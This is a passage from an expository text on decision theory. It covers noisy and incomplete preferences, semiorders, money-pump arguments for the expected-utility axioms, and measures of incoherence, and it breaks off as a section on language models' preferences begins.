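Noise and difficulty may explain much more than the common-ratio effect. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024), participants valued lotteries displayed as 100 boxes, which paid the contents of one box chosen at random. For example, ten boxes might contain $25 each and the other ninety nothing. Participants also valued "deterministic mirrors", which used the same boxes but paid the average of all 100, so the mirror in this example pays $2.50 for certain.

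This mirror involves no risk, so no attitude to risk can justify valuing it at anything other than $2.50. Yet participants overvalued mirrors like this one and undervalued those in which most boxes contained the prize, as prospect theory predicts for lotteries. Participants also appeared loss-averse when valuing mirrors, although nobody could lose money on them. The patterns were often as strong as in the lotteries, and people who showed them in one task tended to show them in the other. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes in valuing complicated objects.

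Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, attribute the result to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one error on the questions testing whether they understood the instructions. These participants chose a clearly worse option five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies. The remaining quarter mostly valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

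Confusion alone could create the pattern. If the possible answers range from $0 to $25, people who answer at random give $12.50 on average. This is too high for a 10% mirror, which is worth $2.50, and too low for a 90% mirror, which is worth $22.50.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, argues that the disagreement depends on which average is used. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the median valuation of mirrors was about right, but the mean still showed the prospect-theory pattern. A shorter response, Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [125]*, adds that mistakes in the direction of this pattern were about three times as common as mistakes in the opposite direction.

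This asymmetry is weaker evidence than it seems, because random answers would be asymmetric too. On a scale from $0 to $25, there is much more room to err above $2.50 than below it. The experiment shows that people can produce prospect-theory patterns without facing any risk, but it doesn't establish how much of their behaviour with real lotteries has the same cause.

Finding the same pattern in a riskless task may also be an unreliable way to identify mistakes. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared this method with two others, one based on specific misconceptions and the other on low confidence. The three methods classified different choices as mistakes and led to different conclusions about people's real attitudes to risk.

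### Drawing a utility function at random

The noise can be in the utility function instead of the scores, so that a person maximises expected utility perfectly on each occasion but with a utility function that varies. For example, suppose a weekend at the seaside has utility 1, one at home has utility 0, and one in town is equally likely to have any utility from 0.5 to 0.7 on a given day. The person prefers lottery L to lottery M when the utility of town is below about 0.545, so they choose L 23% of the time.

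This is a random expected utility model. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, prove that a person's choice probabilities fit such a model exactly when they satisfy four conditions:

- Monotonicity: adding a lottery to the menu never makes the person more likely to choose one that was already there.
- Linearity: mixing every option with the same lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.
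- Extremeness: the person never chooses a lottery that is a mixture of other options on the menu.
- Mixture continuity: the choice probabilities change without jumps as the proportions of a mixture change.

Linearity is the counterpart of the independence axiom. If we mix each of L and M half-and-half with staying home, the difference between their expected utilities halves but keeps its sign on any given day. The person therefore still chooses the mixture containing L 23% of the time. Under the logit rule, that probability would move towards 50%.

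The theorem covers lotteries over a finite set of prizes, and *Random Expected Utility Theory with a Continuum of Prizes* extends it to any amount of money up to a maximum. The theorem also applies to a group whose members have different utility functions, because picking a member at random also picks a utility function at random. A group of exact expected-utility maximisers should therefore choose the safer option equally often in both common-ratio pairs. Kahneman and Tversky found that 80% chose it in one pair and 35% in the other, which is far too large a difference for any mix of tastes to explain.

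Echenique and Tserenjigmid regard this model as the proper noisy version of expected utility. When errors enter the scores directly, the preference behind any single choice almost never satisfies Independence. The logit rule also implies that people will often choose a 50% chance of £10 over a 51% chance of £10, because the scores are nearly equal. Someone with a random utility function never does this if they always prefer more money.

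But participants in the large budget surveys often did make mistakes of this kind, choosing dominated options. Some people also break extremeness, including the students who paid Agranov and Ortoleva for a coin toss between two lotteries. Changing tastes may partly explain why answers vary, but they can't be the only cause.

### Recovering the utility function

If we know what kind of noise a person has, we can often work out their utilities from how frequently they choose each option. Under the logit rule, the frequencies measure differences in expected utility. Suppose someone chooses a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 on 75% of occasions, but over a 90% chance of 4,000 on only 40%. With u(0) = 0 and u(4,000) = 1, the logarithms of the odds give two equations:

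u(3,000) − 0.8 = 1.10s

u(3,000) − 0.9 = −0.41s.

Their solution is s ≈ 0.07 and u(3,000) ≈ 0.87. If these values are right, the person should choose the 3,000 over an 85% chance of 4,000 about 59% of the time, which we can test by asking.

Noise makes utilities easier to infer in one respect. A perfectly consistent person who prefers the certain 3,000 to an 80% chance reveals only that u(3,000) is above 0.8, whereas someone who wavers also reveals roughly how far above 0.8 it is.

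Under random expected utility, u(3,000) varies from day to day and has no single true value. The person chooses the certain 3,000 over a chance p of 4,000 whenever u(3,000) is greater than p that day. The same frequencies therefore imply that u(3,000) is above 0.8 on 75% of days and above 0.9 on 40% of days. Asking the question at many values of p reveals the whole distribution of u(3,000).

We can distinguish random expected utility from the logit rule by shrinking the probabilities. Choices between a certain prize and a chance of a better one aren't always enough, because with a suitable distribution of u(3,000), random expected utility would produce exactly the logit frequencies. If we divide both chances of winning by four, random expected utility predicts the same frequencies as before, while the logit rule predicts that the 75% will fall to 57%. If the person instead switches to choosing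 the riskier option most of the time, neither model fits.

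## What if some options cannot be compared?

In models of noisy choice, a person either prefers one of two lotteries or is exactly indifferent, even if errors obscure this. But someone with little time, or little experience of the outcomes, may have incomplete preferences because they have never worked out how the two lotteries compare.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the completeness axiom. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote their remark that it is "very dubious" whether the idealisation is appropriate. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, thought all the axioms were implausible as descriptions of people, but only completeness was hard to accept even as a standard for how people should choose.

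### The small-improvement test

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks whether you would rather lose your hearing or your ability to walk. Many people have no clear preference, even after long thought. If they were exactly indifferent, they would prefer losing their hearing and getting £10 to losing their ability to walk. But the £10 may make no difference.

Let A+ be a slightly improved version of option A. Someone who is indifferent between options A and B, and prefers A+ to A, must by transitivity prefer A+ to B. If they prefer A+ to A but still can't rank A+ against B, they are not indifferent between A and B.

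The test relies on people being able to say they have no preference, which most experiments don't allow. In *Indifference or indecisiveness*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue that choices can still distinguish indifference from indecision. A person who is indifferent between A and B treats them alike when a third option is available, but when that option is A+, an improved version of A, an undecided person might never choose A and still sometimes choose B. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) applies the same method to people whose answers vary.

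Another approach is to let people put off the decision. According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed in 2006 that two options are incomparable if a person will pay a small price to postpone choosing between them. This isn't conclusive, because someone who expects to learn more about the options also has a reason to wait. In *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set*, Abul Naga and Papi (2019) cite an experiment in which forcing people to choose made them less consistent. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), some participants were free to defer. Most of those whose deferrals didn't fit the standard model were better described by a model in which people have incomplete preferences and choose only when one option beats all the others.

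Real indifference is common too, at least between similar goods. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people select as many options as they liked from 50 menus of gift cards, all worth £20. Anyone who selected a whole menu risked getting a random item from it, so people with a favourite had a reason not to select everything. The choices of 100 participants came reasonably close to fitting a utility function, and 83% of these participants appeared indifferent between at least two options. But the analysis assumes complete preferences, and some people may have selected several items because they were undecided.

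### A set of utility functions

Even without completeness, a single utility function can be consistent with all of a person's preferences, giving A a higher expected utility than B whenever they prefer A. Aumann's theory used such a function. (He published a correction in 1964 because one of the theorems needed stronger assumptions.) But a single function also ranks the pairs that the person hasn't ranked, so it can't show where they are undecided.

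In 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, solved this problem with a multi-utility representation, which is a set U of utility functions that must all agree before one lottery counts as better than another. For a finite list of prizes, their theorem says that such a set exists exactly when preferences satisfy transitivity, Independence, a suitable form of continuity, and the trivial condition that every lottery is at least as good as itself. In symbols,

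A ≿ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B) for every u in U.

If all the functions give A and B equal expected utility, the person is indifferent. If one function ranks A higher and another ranks B higher, the person can't compare them.

In the holiday example, suppose a person is sure that a week at the seaside has utility 1 and staying home has utility 0, but can't decide whether a weekend in town is worth 0.5 or 0.6. L and M are the same lotteries as before, and L+ is L with one percentage point of probability moved from staying home to the seaside.

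| Lottery | Seaside | Weekend | Home | Expected utility if weekend = 0.5 | Expected utility if weekend = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.620 |
| L+ | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.610 | 0.630 |
| M | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.575 | 0.650 |

Both functions rank L+ above L, so the person prefers L+. But the functions rank L and M in opposite orders, and the same is true of L+ and M, so the small improvement isn't enough to make the person prefer L+ to M. An improvement of more than three percentage points would be enough, because the improved L would then score higher than M under both functions.

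The continuity axiom needs restating because the original version requires some mixture of the seaside and home to be exactly as good as the weekend, and for this person no mixture is. A 55% chance of the seaside, for example, is better than the weekend under one function and worse under the other. The new version requires only that if A ≿ B holds for every pair in a sequence that approaches some final pair, it also holds for the final pair.

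We can see why the theorem is true by describing each comparison as a list of changes in probability, as Lim and Strzalecki did. For example, moving from L to L+ changes the chances of seaside, weekend and home by +1, 0 and −1 percentage points. We then collect every list that the person considers at least as good as no change. By Independence, doubling or halving a list keeps it in the collection. Independence and transitivity together imply that the sum of any two lists in the collection is also in it. The collection is therefore a convex cone, and continuity means that it includes its boundary. Any such cone can be cut out of the surrounding space by planes through the origin, and each plane corresponds to a utility function. In the holiday example, the cone is a wedge with two edges, one for each value of the weekend. If preferences are complete and the person isn't indifferent between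 everything, one plane is enough, which gives von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

The set is only loosely unique, because we can change the unit and zero point of each function separately, or add averages of functions already in the set, without affecting any ranking. The rankings are therefore the same whether the person is torn between 0.5 and 0.6 or considers every value in between possible.

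Leonetti (2022) proves in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* that the theorem still holds for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes when the set of prizes is infinite but countable, such as all whole numbers of pounds. For larger sets of prizes, it can fail unless the continuity condition is stronger.

### Narrowing the set

Each function in the set is one way the person could make up their mind. Suppose they think longer about the weekend and decide it is better than a 56% chance of the seaside. The weekend's utility is now between 0.56 and 0.6, and M beats L throughout this range. L+ and M are still unranked, because at 0.56 L+ scores 0.622 and M scores 0.620. If the person then decides that the weekend is worth at least 0.57, M beats L+ as well.

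Removing functions from the set can fill in missing comparisons but never reverses a ranking, since all the remaining functions already gave that ranking. Abul Naga and Papi study this kind of learning for a finite list of options, where at each stage the person keeps their existing rankings and adds new ones. With options x, y and z, the person could end with any of six complete rankings, depending on what they learn. For example, they might first find that x beats y, then that z beats y, and finally that x beats z. It is a strong assumption that people never take back an earlier ranking, since deliberation can also change a person's mind.

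Thinking may not help much if the person is unsure about the probabilities. The blog post *Objections to the VNM utility theorem, part 2* (2013) considers someone who knows exactly how much they value each outcome but has no sensible way to estimate the probabilities in the lotteries. Their best guesses would narrow the grey area only slightly. We can represent such a person by a set of probability functions instead of a set of utility functions.

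Evidence may leave a set of probabilities unchanged. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an urn contains one white ball and another that is either white or red. You have no idea which color the second ball is, so your set includes every probability from 0 to 1 that it is white. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, shows you that it is white, and puts it back. Each draw doubles the odds that the second ball is white, but doubling all the odds in your set gives the same set again, so you never learn anything about the ball. If your set had ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, ten white draws would have raised every probability in it above 0.996. The problem arises because the initial set includes probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and 1.

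### Ties within a tolerance

A person can also fail to rank options because the differences between them are too small to notice. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) gives the example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If we prepare 401 cups, starting with one cube and adding a hundredth of a cube more to each, this person can't tell any cup from the next but can easily tell the first from the last.

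The program that tied options with scores less than 0.05 apart works the same way. Given lotteries worth 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38, it ties each with the next but strictly prefers the last to the first. Luce called this kind of ordering a semiorder. Its ties are not transitive, although its strict preferences are.

A utility function can still represent these preferences if we add a threshold t:

A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B) + t.

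Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 which preferences have this form, a result that *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) restates. For a finite list of options, none of which is preferred to itself, two conditions are enough:

- If A ≻ B and C ≻ D, then A ≻ D or C ≻ B.
- If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then for any D, A ≻ D or D ≻ C.

The undecided holidaymaker breaks the first condition. Let M+ be M with one percentage point moved from home to the seaside. The holidaymaker prefers L+ to L and M+ to M, but can't rank L+ against M or M+ against L. No single utility function with a threshold, however large, can produce this pattern. By contrast, someone with a tolerance of 0.05 wouldn't notice that L+ is better than L. The small-improvement test therefore needs to check both whether A+ beats A and whether it beats B.

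A person with a set of utility functions satisfies Independence, but a person with a threshold may not. With a threshold of 0.05, a person prefers a lottery worth 0.38 to one worth 0.30. If we mix each lottery half-and-half with staying home, the mixtures are worth 0.19 and 0.15, so they tie. An equivalent of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for semiorders therefore needs different axioms. Peter Fishburn noted this as an open problem in 1968, and *Expected Scott-Suppes utility representation* (2018) solves it with axioms under which a person prefers A to B exactly when EU(A) is greater than EU(B) by more than a fixed threshold.

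The threshold can also vary between options. Each option then has a lower and an upper utility, and one option beats another only if its lower utility is above the other's upper utility. *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) develops a version for lotteries. Intervals lose some information that a set of functions keeps. L is worth between 0.600 and 0.620 and L+ between 0.610 and 0.630, so the intervals overlap and don't rank L+ above L, even though L+ is better under both functions.

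### Choosing when no option wins

An undecided person may still have to choose. A permissive rule, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes as popular, allows any option that is best under at least one function in the set. The holidaymaker may therefore take either L or M.

This rule can go wrong when a person considers decisions separately. The textbook's example is a person whose probability for some event ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. One bet pays £1.40 if the event happens and loses £1 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Each bet has an expected payoff anywhere from −£0.52 to £0.92, so the person may refuse both. But accepting both guarantees a gain of £0.40. Someone who considered the two bets together would see that accepting both beats refusing both at every probability in the range. (Whether a trader could also lead such a person into a certain loss depends on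 how they choose over a series of trades.)

The person could toss a fair coin to choose between L and M. By Independence, the toss is neither better nor worse than either option alone, so it is allowed but gains nothing. With three options, randomising can help. Suppose A scores 1 under one utility function and 0 under the other, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.4 under both. Neither A nor B beats C, but a coin toss between A and B has an expected utility of 0.5 under both functions, so it beats C.

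Another rule is to keep the default unless some alternative is better under every function. Two people with identical preferences may then end up with different holidays, because each keeps the one they started with. If the weekend is worth between 0.5 and 0.6, someone who has booked it won't exchange it for less than a 60% chance of the seaside, while someone who hasn't will give up at most a 50% chance of the seaside to get it. This gap looks like the endowment effect, in which people ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but it doesn't require any attachment to what they own.

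A person with more time can calculate bounds and decide whether to keep thinking. M's expected utility minus L's is between −0.025 and 0.03, so they lose at most 0.025 by choosing M now and at most 0.03 by choosing L. If further thought would lower their utility by more than 0.025, they should choose M now. If it takes little effort, they should try to narrow the range for the weekend's value, and they can stop as soon as the whole range is on one side of 0.545. Bounding the difference is better than bounding each lottery separately, since separate intervals can overlap even when the choice is clear.

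Other rules combine the functions into a single score, for example by averaging the worst and best cases with fixed weights. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, tested a rule of this kind for unknown probabilities. They used data from 154 people who divided money between three accounts, only one of which would pay out. People knew that one account had a one-third chance of paying out, but not how the remaining two-thirds was split between the other two. The rule fitted 43% of people better than models that treat all three accounts as equally likely, and those models were the better fit for 45%. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was usually just above one-half, the value at which the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility. Since participants had to choose every time, the data can't show how many were undecided.

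Any rule that gives each option a single score makes choices look complete, so an observer who sees only the choices may conclude that the person has one ranking. But the underlying preferences still lack two things that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides. A menu may have no best option, only several that no other option beats. An outcome also no longer has a single utility on a fixed scale. The weekend is worth between 0.5 and 0.6 to the holidaymaker, who may make up a number if asked to be more precise.

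## Does the risk of exploitation push decision-makers towards expected utility?

Inconsistent choices can leave a decision-maker worse off. If people notice these losses and change their habits, and competition removes the companies and machines that don't, then capable decision-makers should gradually come to resemble expected-utility maximisers. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, defends the first of these claims. It argues that anyone whose choices fit no utility function is following a "dominated" strategy, meaning that some other strategy would have served them strictly better.

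In one of its examples, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, and a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant rather than ten dialysis machines saves one person instead of 30. To avoid such waste, the administrator has to spend as if every life had the same price, at least when each purchase is small compared with the budget.

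Expected utility requires people to treat probabilities consistently as well as to set consistent prices. The usual way to argue for the axioms is to describe a money pump for each one.

### Three contracts and a dean

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells the story of a new professor in 1955 who is choosing between three contracts:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
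| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the preferred contract is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, but prefers C to A because C pays much more. Starting with A, the professor pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

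A professor who knew about all three offers could avoid this by looking ahead. If they accepted B, they would then pay to return to A, and would end up with their original contract and $60 less. They would rather stop at C, so they pay only once, for a contract they prefer to the original.

Gustafsson replies that other pumps work on people who look ahead. We can build a simple one from the same contracts. The dean plans to offer B in exchange for A and then, if the professor refuses, C in exchange for A. Both swaps are free, and accepting either one ends the offers. For $20, the dean will make neither offer. The professor reasons backwards from the last offer. They would take C then, so refusing B means getting C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept B. But they prefer A to B by more than $20, so they pay the dean to make no offers, even though they could have kept A for free by refusing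 both.

Another defence is resolute choice, which means making a plan at the start and sticking to it. A resolute professor decides to refuse both offers and does so, even though they would prefer C when the last offer comes. Gustafsson argues that this defence fails when it is spelled out in detail. The professor does keep the $20, so the dispute is about whether it can be rational to act against a present preference because of an earlier plan.

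### Pumps for the other axioms

Arbital's pump for Independence uses a variant of Allais's problem. A person prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A fair coin will be tossed. They get nothing if it lands heads, and if it lands tails, a switch determines whether they get the certain million or the 90% gamble. The switch starts at the certain million. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move it to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move it back. Compared with leaving the switch alone, they lose two pennies on tails and one on heads.

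A LessWrong post, *On The Independence Axiom*, objects that obeying Independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding such losses. It cites Peter Hammond's 1988 result that Independence follows if a person always carries out their plans and, at each stage, considers only what can still happen. A resolute person can drop the second condition. They move the switch to the gamble and leave it there after tails, as they had planned.

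According to the post, people who predict their own changes of mind are also safe. This holds in Arbital's example because they foresee moving the switch back and so never pay to move it. But if moving the switch is free and the experimenter offers to glue it in place for a penny, someone who expects to move it back will pay for the glue, although they could have had the same gamble for free by moving the switch once and leaving it. Predicting changes of mind therefore doesn't fully protect people who can't stick to a plan.

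*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) extends the method to people who dislike unknown probabilities. In the earlier urn example, a person who thought that between 40% and 60% of the balls were red valued a £100 bet on red at £40. They would value a £100 bet on a fair coin landing heads at £50, so they would pay £5 to swap the red bet for the heads bet. Now suppose someone tosses the coin, draws a ball, and reveals only whether the results match, where heads matches red and tails matches black. If they match, the two bets pay the same. If they don't, the heads bet pays when the ball is black, and the person has no reason to favour either colour. Either way, the person now finds the two bets equally good, so they will swap back if paid a penny, leaving them with their original bet and £4.99 poorer.

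Elga and Gustafsson prove that anyone who prefers heads to red and also tails to black will face a similar reversal, provided that their preferences are complete and transitive and that they ignore possibilities the evidence has ruled out. The proof doesn't assume any particular theory of how people represent unknown probabilities.

Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump against someone who violates continuity. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept even the smallest risk of C for a chance of A. They would pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of C, and the same penny to remove a risk a thousand times smaller. This may be foolish, but they get a lower risk of C for the penny, so the loss isn't certain. Bales (2023) concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that even a decision-maker nobody could exploit need not be an expected-utility maximiser.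 Bales still thinks it reasonable to assume continuity to keep the model simple.

### Pumping an undecided person

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and Independence assume that preferences are complete, so it matters whether a pump also works on someone who can't compare some options. The undecided holidaymaker, whose preferences need two utility functions to represent them, prefers L+ to L but can't rank M against either. If they hold L+, they might swap it for M, since they don't prefer L+ to M, and then swap M for L. They would end up with L when they could have kept L+.

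But nothing compelled them to make these trades. Elliott Thornley, whom Bales cites, argues that money pumps give us no reason to expect advanced AI systems to have complete preferences. The holidaymaker can follow a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up L+ for M, they would refuse L, which is worse than L+. This is consistent with their preferences, because they don't prefer L to M. They would be unable to follow the policy only if every remaining option were worse than something they had turned down, and someone who knows the offers in advance, looks ahead and has transitive strict preferences would avoid that situation.

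The same criticism applies to the theorems cited for the exploitation argument. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to a utility function and does not involve losses. Arbital acknowledges that its examples are not proofs and refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which does concern dominated strategies. But Wald's theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that avoiding losses requires them.

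A common reply is that the policy completes the person's preferences in practice. Someone who will trade L+ and M back and forth but never accept L acts as if the weekend were worth about 0.564, the value at which L+ and M have the same expected utility. Bales wants to predict behaviour, not judge whether it is rational, and suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose.

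However, the utility function that fits depends on which offers came first. If the holidaymaker had started with L and never seen L+, they might have traded L and M back and forth, which fits a value of about 0.545. No single function fits both histories, although the preferences behind them are the same. The policy protects the person from exploitation and keeps each run of trades consistent, but it doesn't give them one ranking for every new set of offers.

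*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a formal rule for such a person, intended to ensure that they never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. A reader objects in a comment that the person still completes their preferences under this rule, just at the first moment, when they settle on a plan.

A more cautious policy, trading only for something one definitely prefers, can miss gains. Someone who holds L+ and follows this policy is safe, because they refuse M. But if they hold L and can get L+ only by taking M first, they refuse M and keep L. The post *Why Not Subagents* claims that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising utility, and a critic responds in the comments that the post considers only this short-sighted policy.

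### Does an inconsistent person have a reason to change?

Even when a money pump works, its victim may not see why they should change their preferences. The professor thought each swap was worth more than the $20 it cost. An outsider sees $60 wasted, but the professor could equally describe the afternoon as three improvements at a fair price. It isn't obvious why the loss should count for more than the improvements.

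As a partial answer, someone who knows the whole sequence can compare its end with its beginning. The professor prefers contract A to contract A with $60 less, and has no opposing preference between the two. This is a reason to refuse the sequence, but it does not determine which preference the professor should give up.

Giving up a preference cycle can also look like a mistake beforehand. Suppose the professor hires an agent who has the same preferences, except that the agent prefers A to C. The agent is consistent, but will spend the professor's money to get A instead of C, when the professor prefers C. Bales makes this point about AI systems that design their successors. A system with a preference cycle may prefer not to design a consistent successor, because the successor will pay for things that the original would pay to avoid.

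Inconsistent valuations can leave someone with no basis for deciding how to fix them. If someone is always willing to exchange an apple for £1, and also to exchange £2 for an apple, they are willing to turn £2 into £1. By repeating the trades, they can reach any lower sum. If they are indifferent at both prices, they are also willing to reverse the trades, and so are implicitly indifferent between all sums of money. Taken literally, these valuations give them no more reason to become consistent than to become less so. But people who notice that they have put two prices on an apple seem to treat at least one as an error, which suggests that they already want their valuations to be consistent. Other decision-makers may not have this further preference.

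### Measuring a guaranteed loss

Some inconsistencies are much worse than others. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *Measures of incoherence* (2002) compares them by the rate at which a trader can force a loss. Its method applies to probabilities instead of preferences between outcomes. Suppose someone will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells them both tickets receives £1.20 and pays out £1, so the buyer loses 20p whether or not it rains.

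Doubling the number of tickets doubles the loss without making the buyer any more inconsistent. Schervish and colleagues therefore divide the loss by the size of the bets and take the highest rate that a trader could achieve by adjusting the stakes. They discuss several ways to measure size, which give different rates for the same buyer:

| Size of each bet | Rate, using the total size | Rate, using the largest bet |
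| --- | --- | --- |
| The £1 prize | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The 60p that the buyer could lose | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| The 40p that the trader could lose | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A rate therefore means little unless one knows which measure produced it, and comparisons between people need to use the same one.

Schervish and colleagues also apply the method to statisticians who always test hypotheses at the 5% level. Suppose a statistician has to decide from one noisy measurement whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and both kinds of error are equally bad. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 1, the 5% test is best for someone who began 76% confident that the quantity was 0. If the standard deviation is 2, it is best for someone who began 67% confident. The instrument's precision shouldn't affect the statistician's initial opinion, so the practice is incoherent, at a rate of up to about 0.08 if the size of the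 bets is measured by the total the statistician could lose. But statisticians don't usually bet on their tests, so they don't lose money this way in practice.

The measure may also help with unfinished calculations. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose it as a guide for people who are uncertain about logic or mathematics, such as the value of a remote digit of π.

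### When a repair makes things worse

Few people can become perfectly coherent, so it matters whether getting closer is worthwhile. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue that it is. According to Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, they proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a less incoherent set that is more accurate whatever happens. Some ways of becoming more coherent also reduce the guaranteed loss.

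This doesn't mean that every repair improves a person's decisions. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, describes Joshua, who knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time but gives both heads and tails a probability of 0.2. A trader can buy a £1 ticket on each from Joshua for 20p, which guarantees a loss of 60p, or 30% of the total prizes. If Joshua raises both probabilities to 0.5, the guaranteed loss disappears and the probabilities become more accurate however the coin lands. But suppose Joshua then has to choose between these options:

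| Option | Utility if heads | Utility if tails | True expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

G is better when the probability of heads is below 1/3. Before the repair, Joshua could use the probability of 0.2 for heads and choose G. After it, Joshua chooses F and loses 0.8 on average. Joshua would still have chosen G if both probabilities had been raised only to 0.3. Raising them to 0.4 would have led to the same average loss as the repair and still left Joshua open to a guaranteed loss.

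The result depends on which of the two original probabilities Joshua would have used. If he had relied on the 0.2 for tails, he would have chosen F from the start. Konek's preferred repair leaves heads at 0.2 and raises tails to 0.8, which leads to G whichever probability he uses. This repair uses what Joshua knows about the coin, while the move to 0.5 uses only the fact that the two probabilities should add up to 1. Staffel suggests moving to the nearest coherent probabilities only for people who lack information like Joshua's.

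Luck can also change which of two people is closer to coherence. In Babic's example, two people with incoherent opinions about a coin's bias toss it once and both update by Bayes' rule. The person who was more coherent stays so if the coin lands heads, but becomes the less coherent of the two if it lands tails. The updating rule may be part of the problem, because it isn't defined for people who start out incoherent, as De Bona and Staffel (2021) note in *Updating Incoherent Credences*. They also work out what a suitable plan for updating should look like.

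Preferences between goods raise the same difficulty. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of a person choosing between cars:

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

The buyer takes the safer car when the prices are within $1,000 of each other, and the cheaper car otherwise. As a result, they choose car A over B, B over C, and C over A. Removing the $1,000 tolerance makes the choices transitive, but the buyer then always takes the cheaper car, however dangerous it is.

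Suppose that each star is really worth $1,000 to the buyer. A is better than B by $1,100, and B is better than C by $700. Over the three pairwise choices, the inconsistent rule makes one mistake, choosing C over A, which costs $1,800. The consistent rule gets all three wrong and loses $3,600. As with the greedy rule in Camara's trilemma, the less consistent rule does better.

### How often does anyone meet a money pump?

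A dealer could exploit the inconsistent car buyer by charging $100 for each swap from A to C to B and back to A, making $300 a round. The consistent rule would prevent this but lose the buyer an extra $1,800, so adopting it would be worthwhile only if the buyer would otherwise go round more than six times. Most people would notice sooner, and they could then stop trading without changing how they choose cars.

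If the buyer has time to work out what a star is worth and score every car, they can avoid both the mistakes and the money pump. The case for consistency is therefore stronger when thinking takes little effort. When it takes more, Bales points out, that effort could go into something more useful, such as learning about finance. A person can satisfy every axiom and still lose their savings to a fraudster or to someone who knows the market better. By contrast, an exploiter has to know the victim's preferences and control the right goods to run a money pump.

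Some successful institutions have remained exploitable for a long time. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent, as the academic's three daily rankings of meeting places did. Companies face strong competition, so Bales infers that either these cycles rarely cost them much or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

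Economies may be another example. As *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* observes, someone who fears an event may spend money preparing for it, which leaves them with less influence if it doesn't happen. What the economy produces in a dry year can then depend on how likely a flood had seemed, which violates Independence. Even so, economies have become more capable over time.

Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation pushes capable decision-makers towards maximising expected utility, mainly in situations they meet often or where somebody is likely to take advantage of them. This is weaker than claiming that they will maximise it. A bank that quotes inconsistent exchange rates meets both conditions, since traders look for such errors all day. The hospital administrator has a reason to be consistent even without an exploiter, because every million spent badly means fewer lives saved.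 Someone who can't decide between two holidays is unlikely to face that choice often or to be exploited over it.

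## Do language models choose as if they maximised expected utility?

Language models are convenient subjects for testing the axioms because they can answer thousands of questions without tiring or remembering their earlier answers. Researchers have tested whether a model's stated choices are consistent with one another, whether they stay the same when the wording changes, and whether they match what the model does when it isn't asked about its preferences. The evidence for consistency is good, at least for rankings of outcomes. The evidence for stability under rewording is mixed, and the evidence that stated choices guide other behaviour is weak.

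### Fitting a utility function to stated choices

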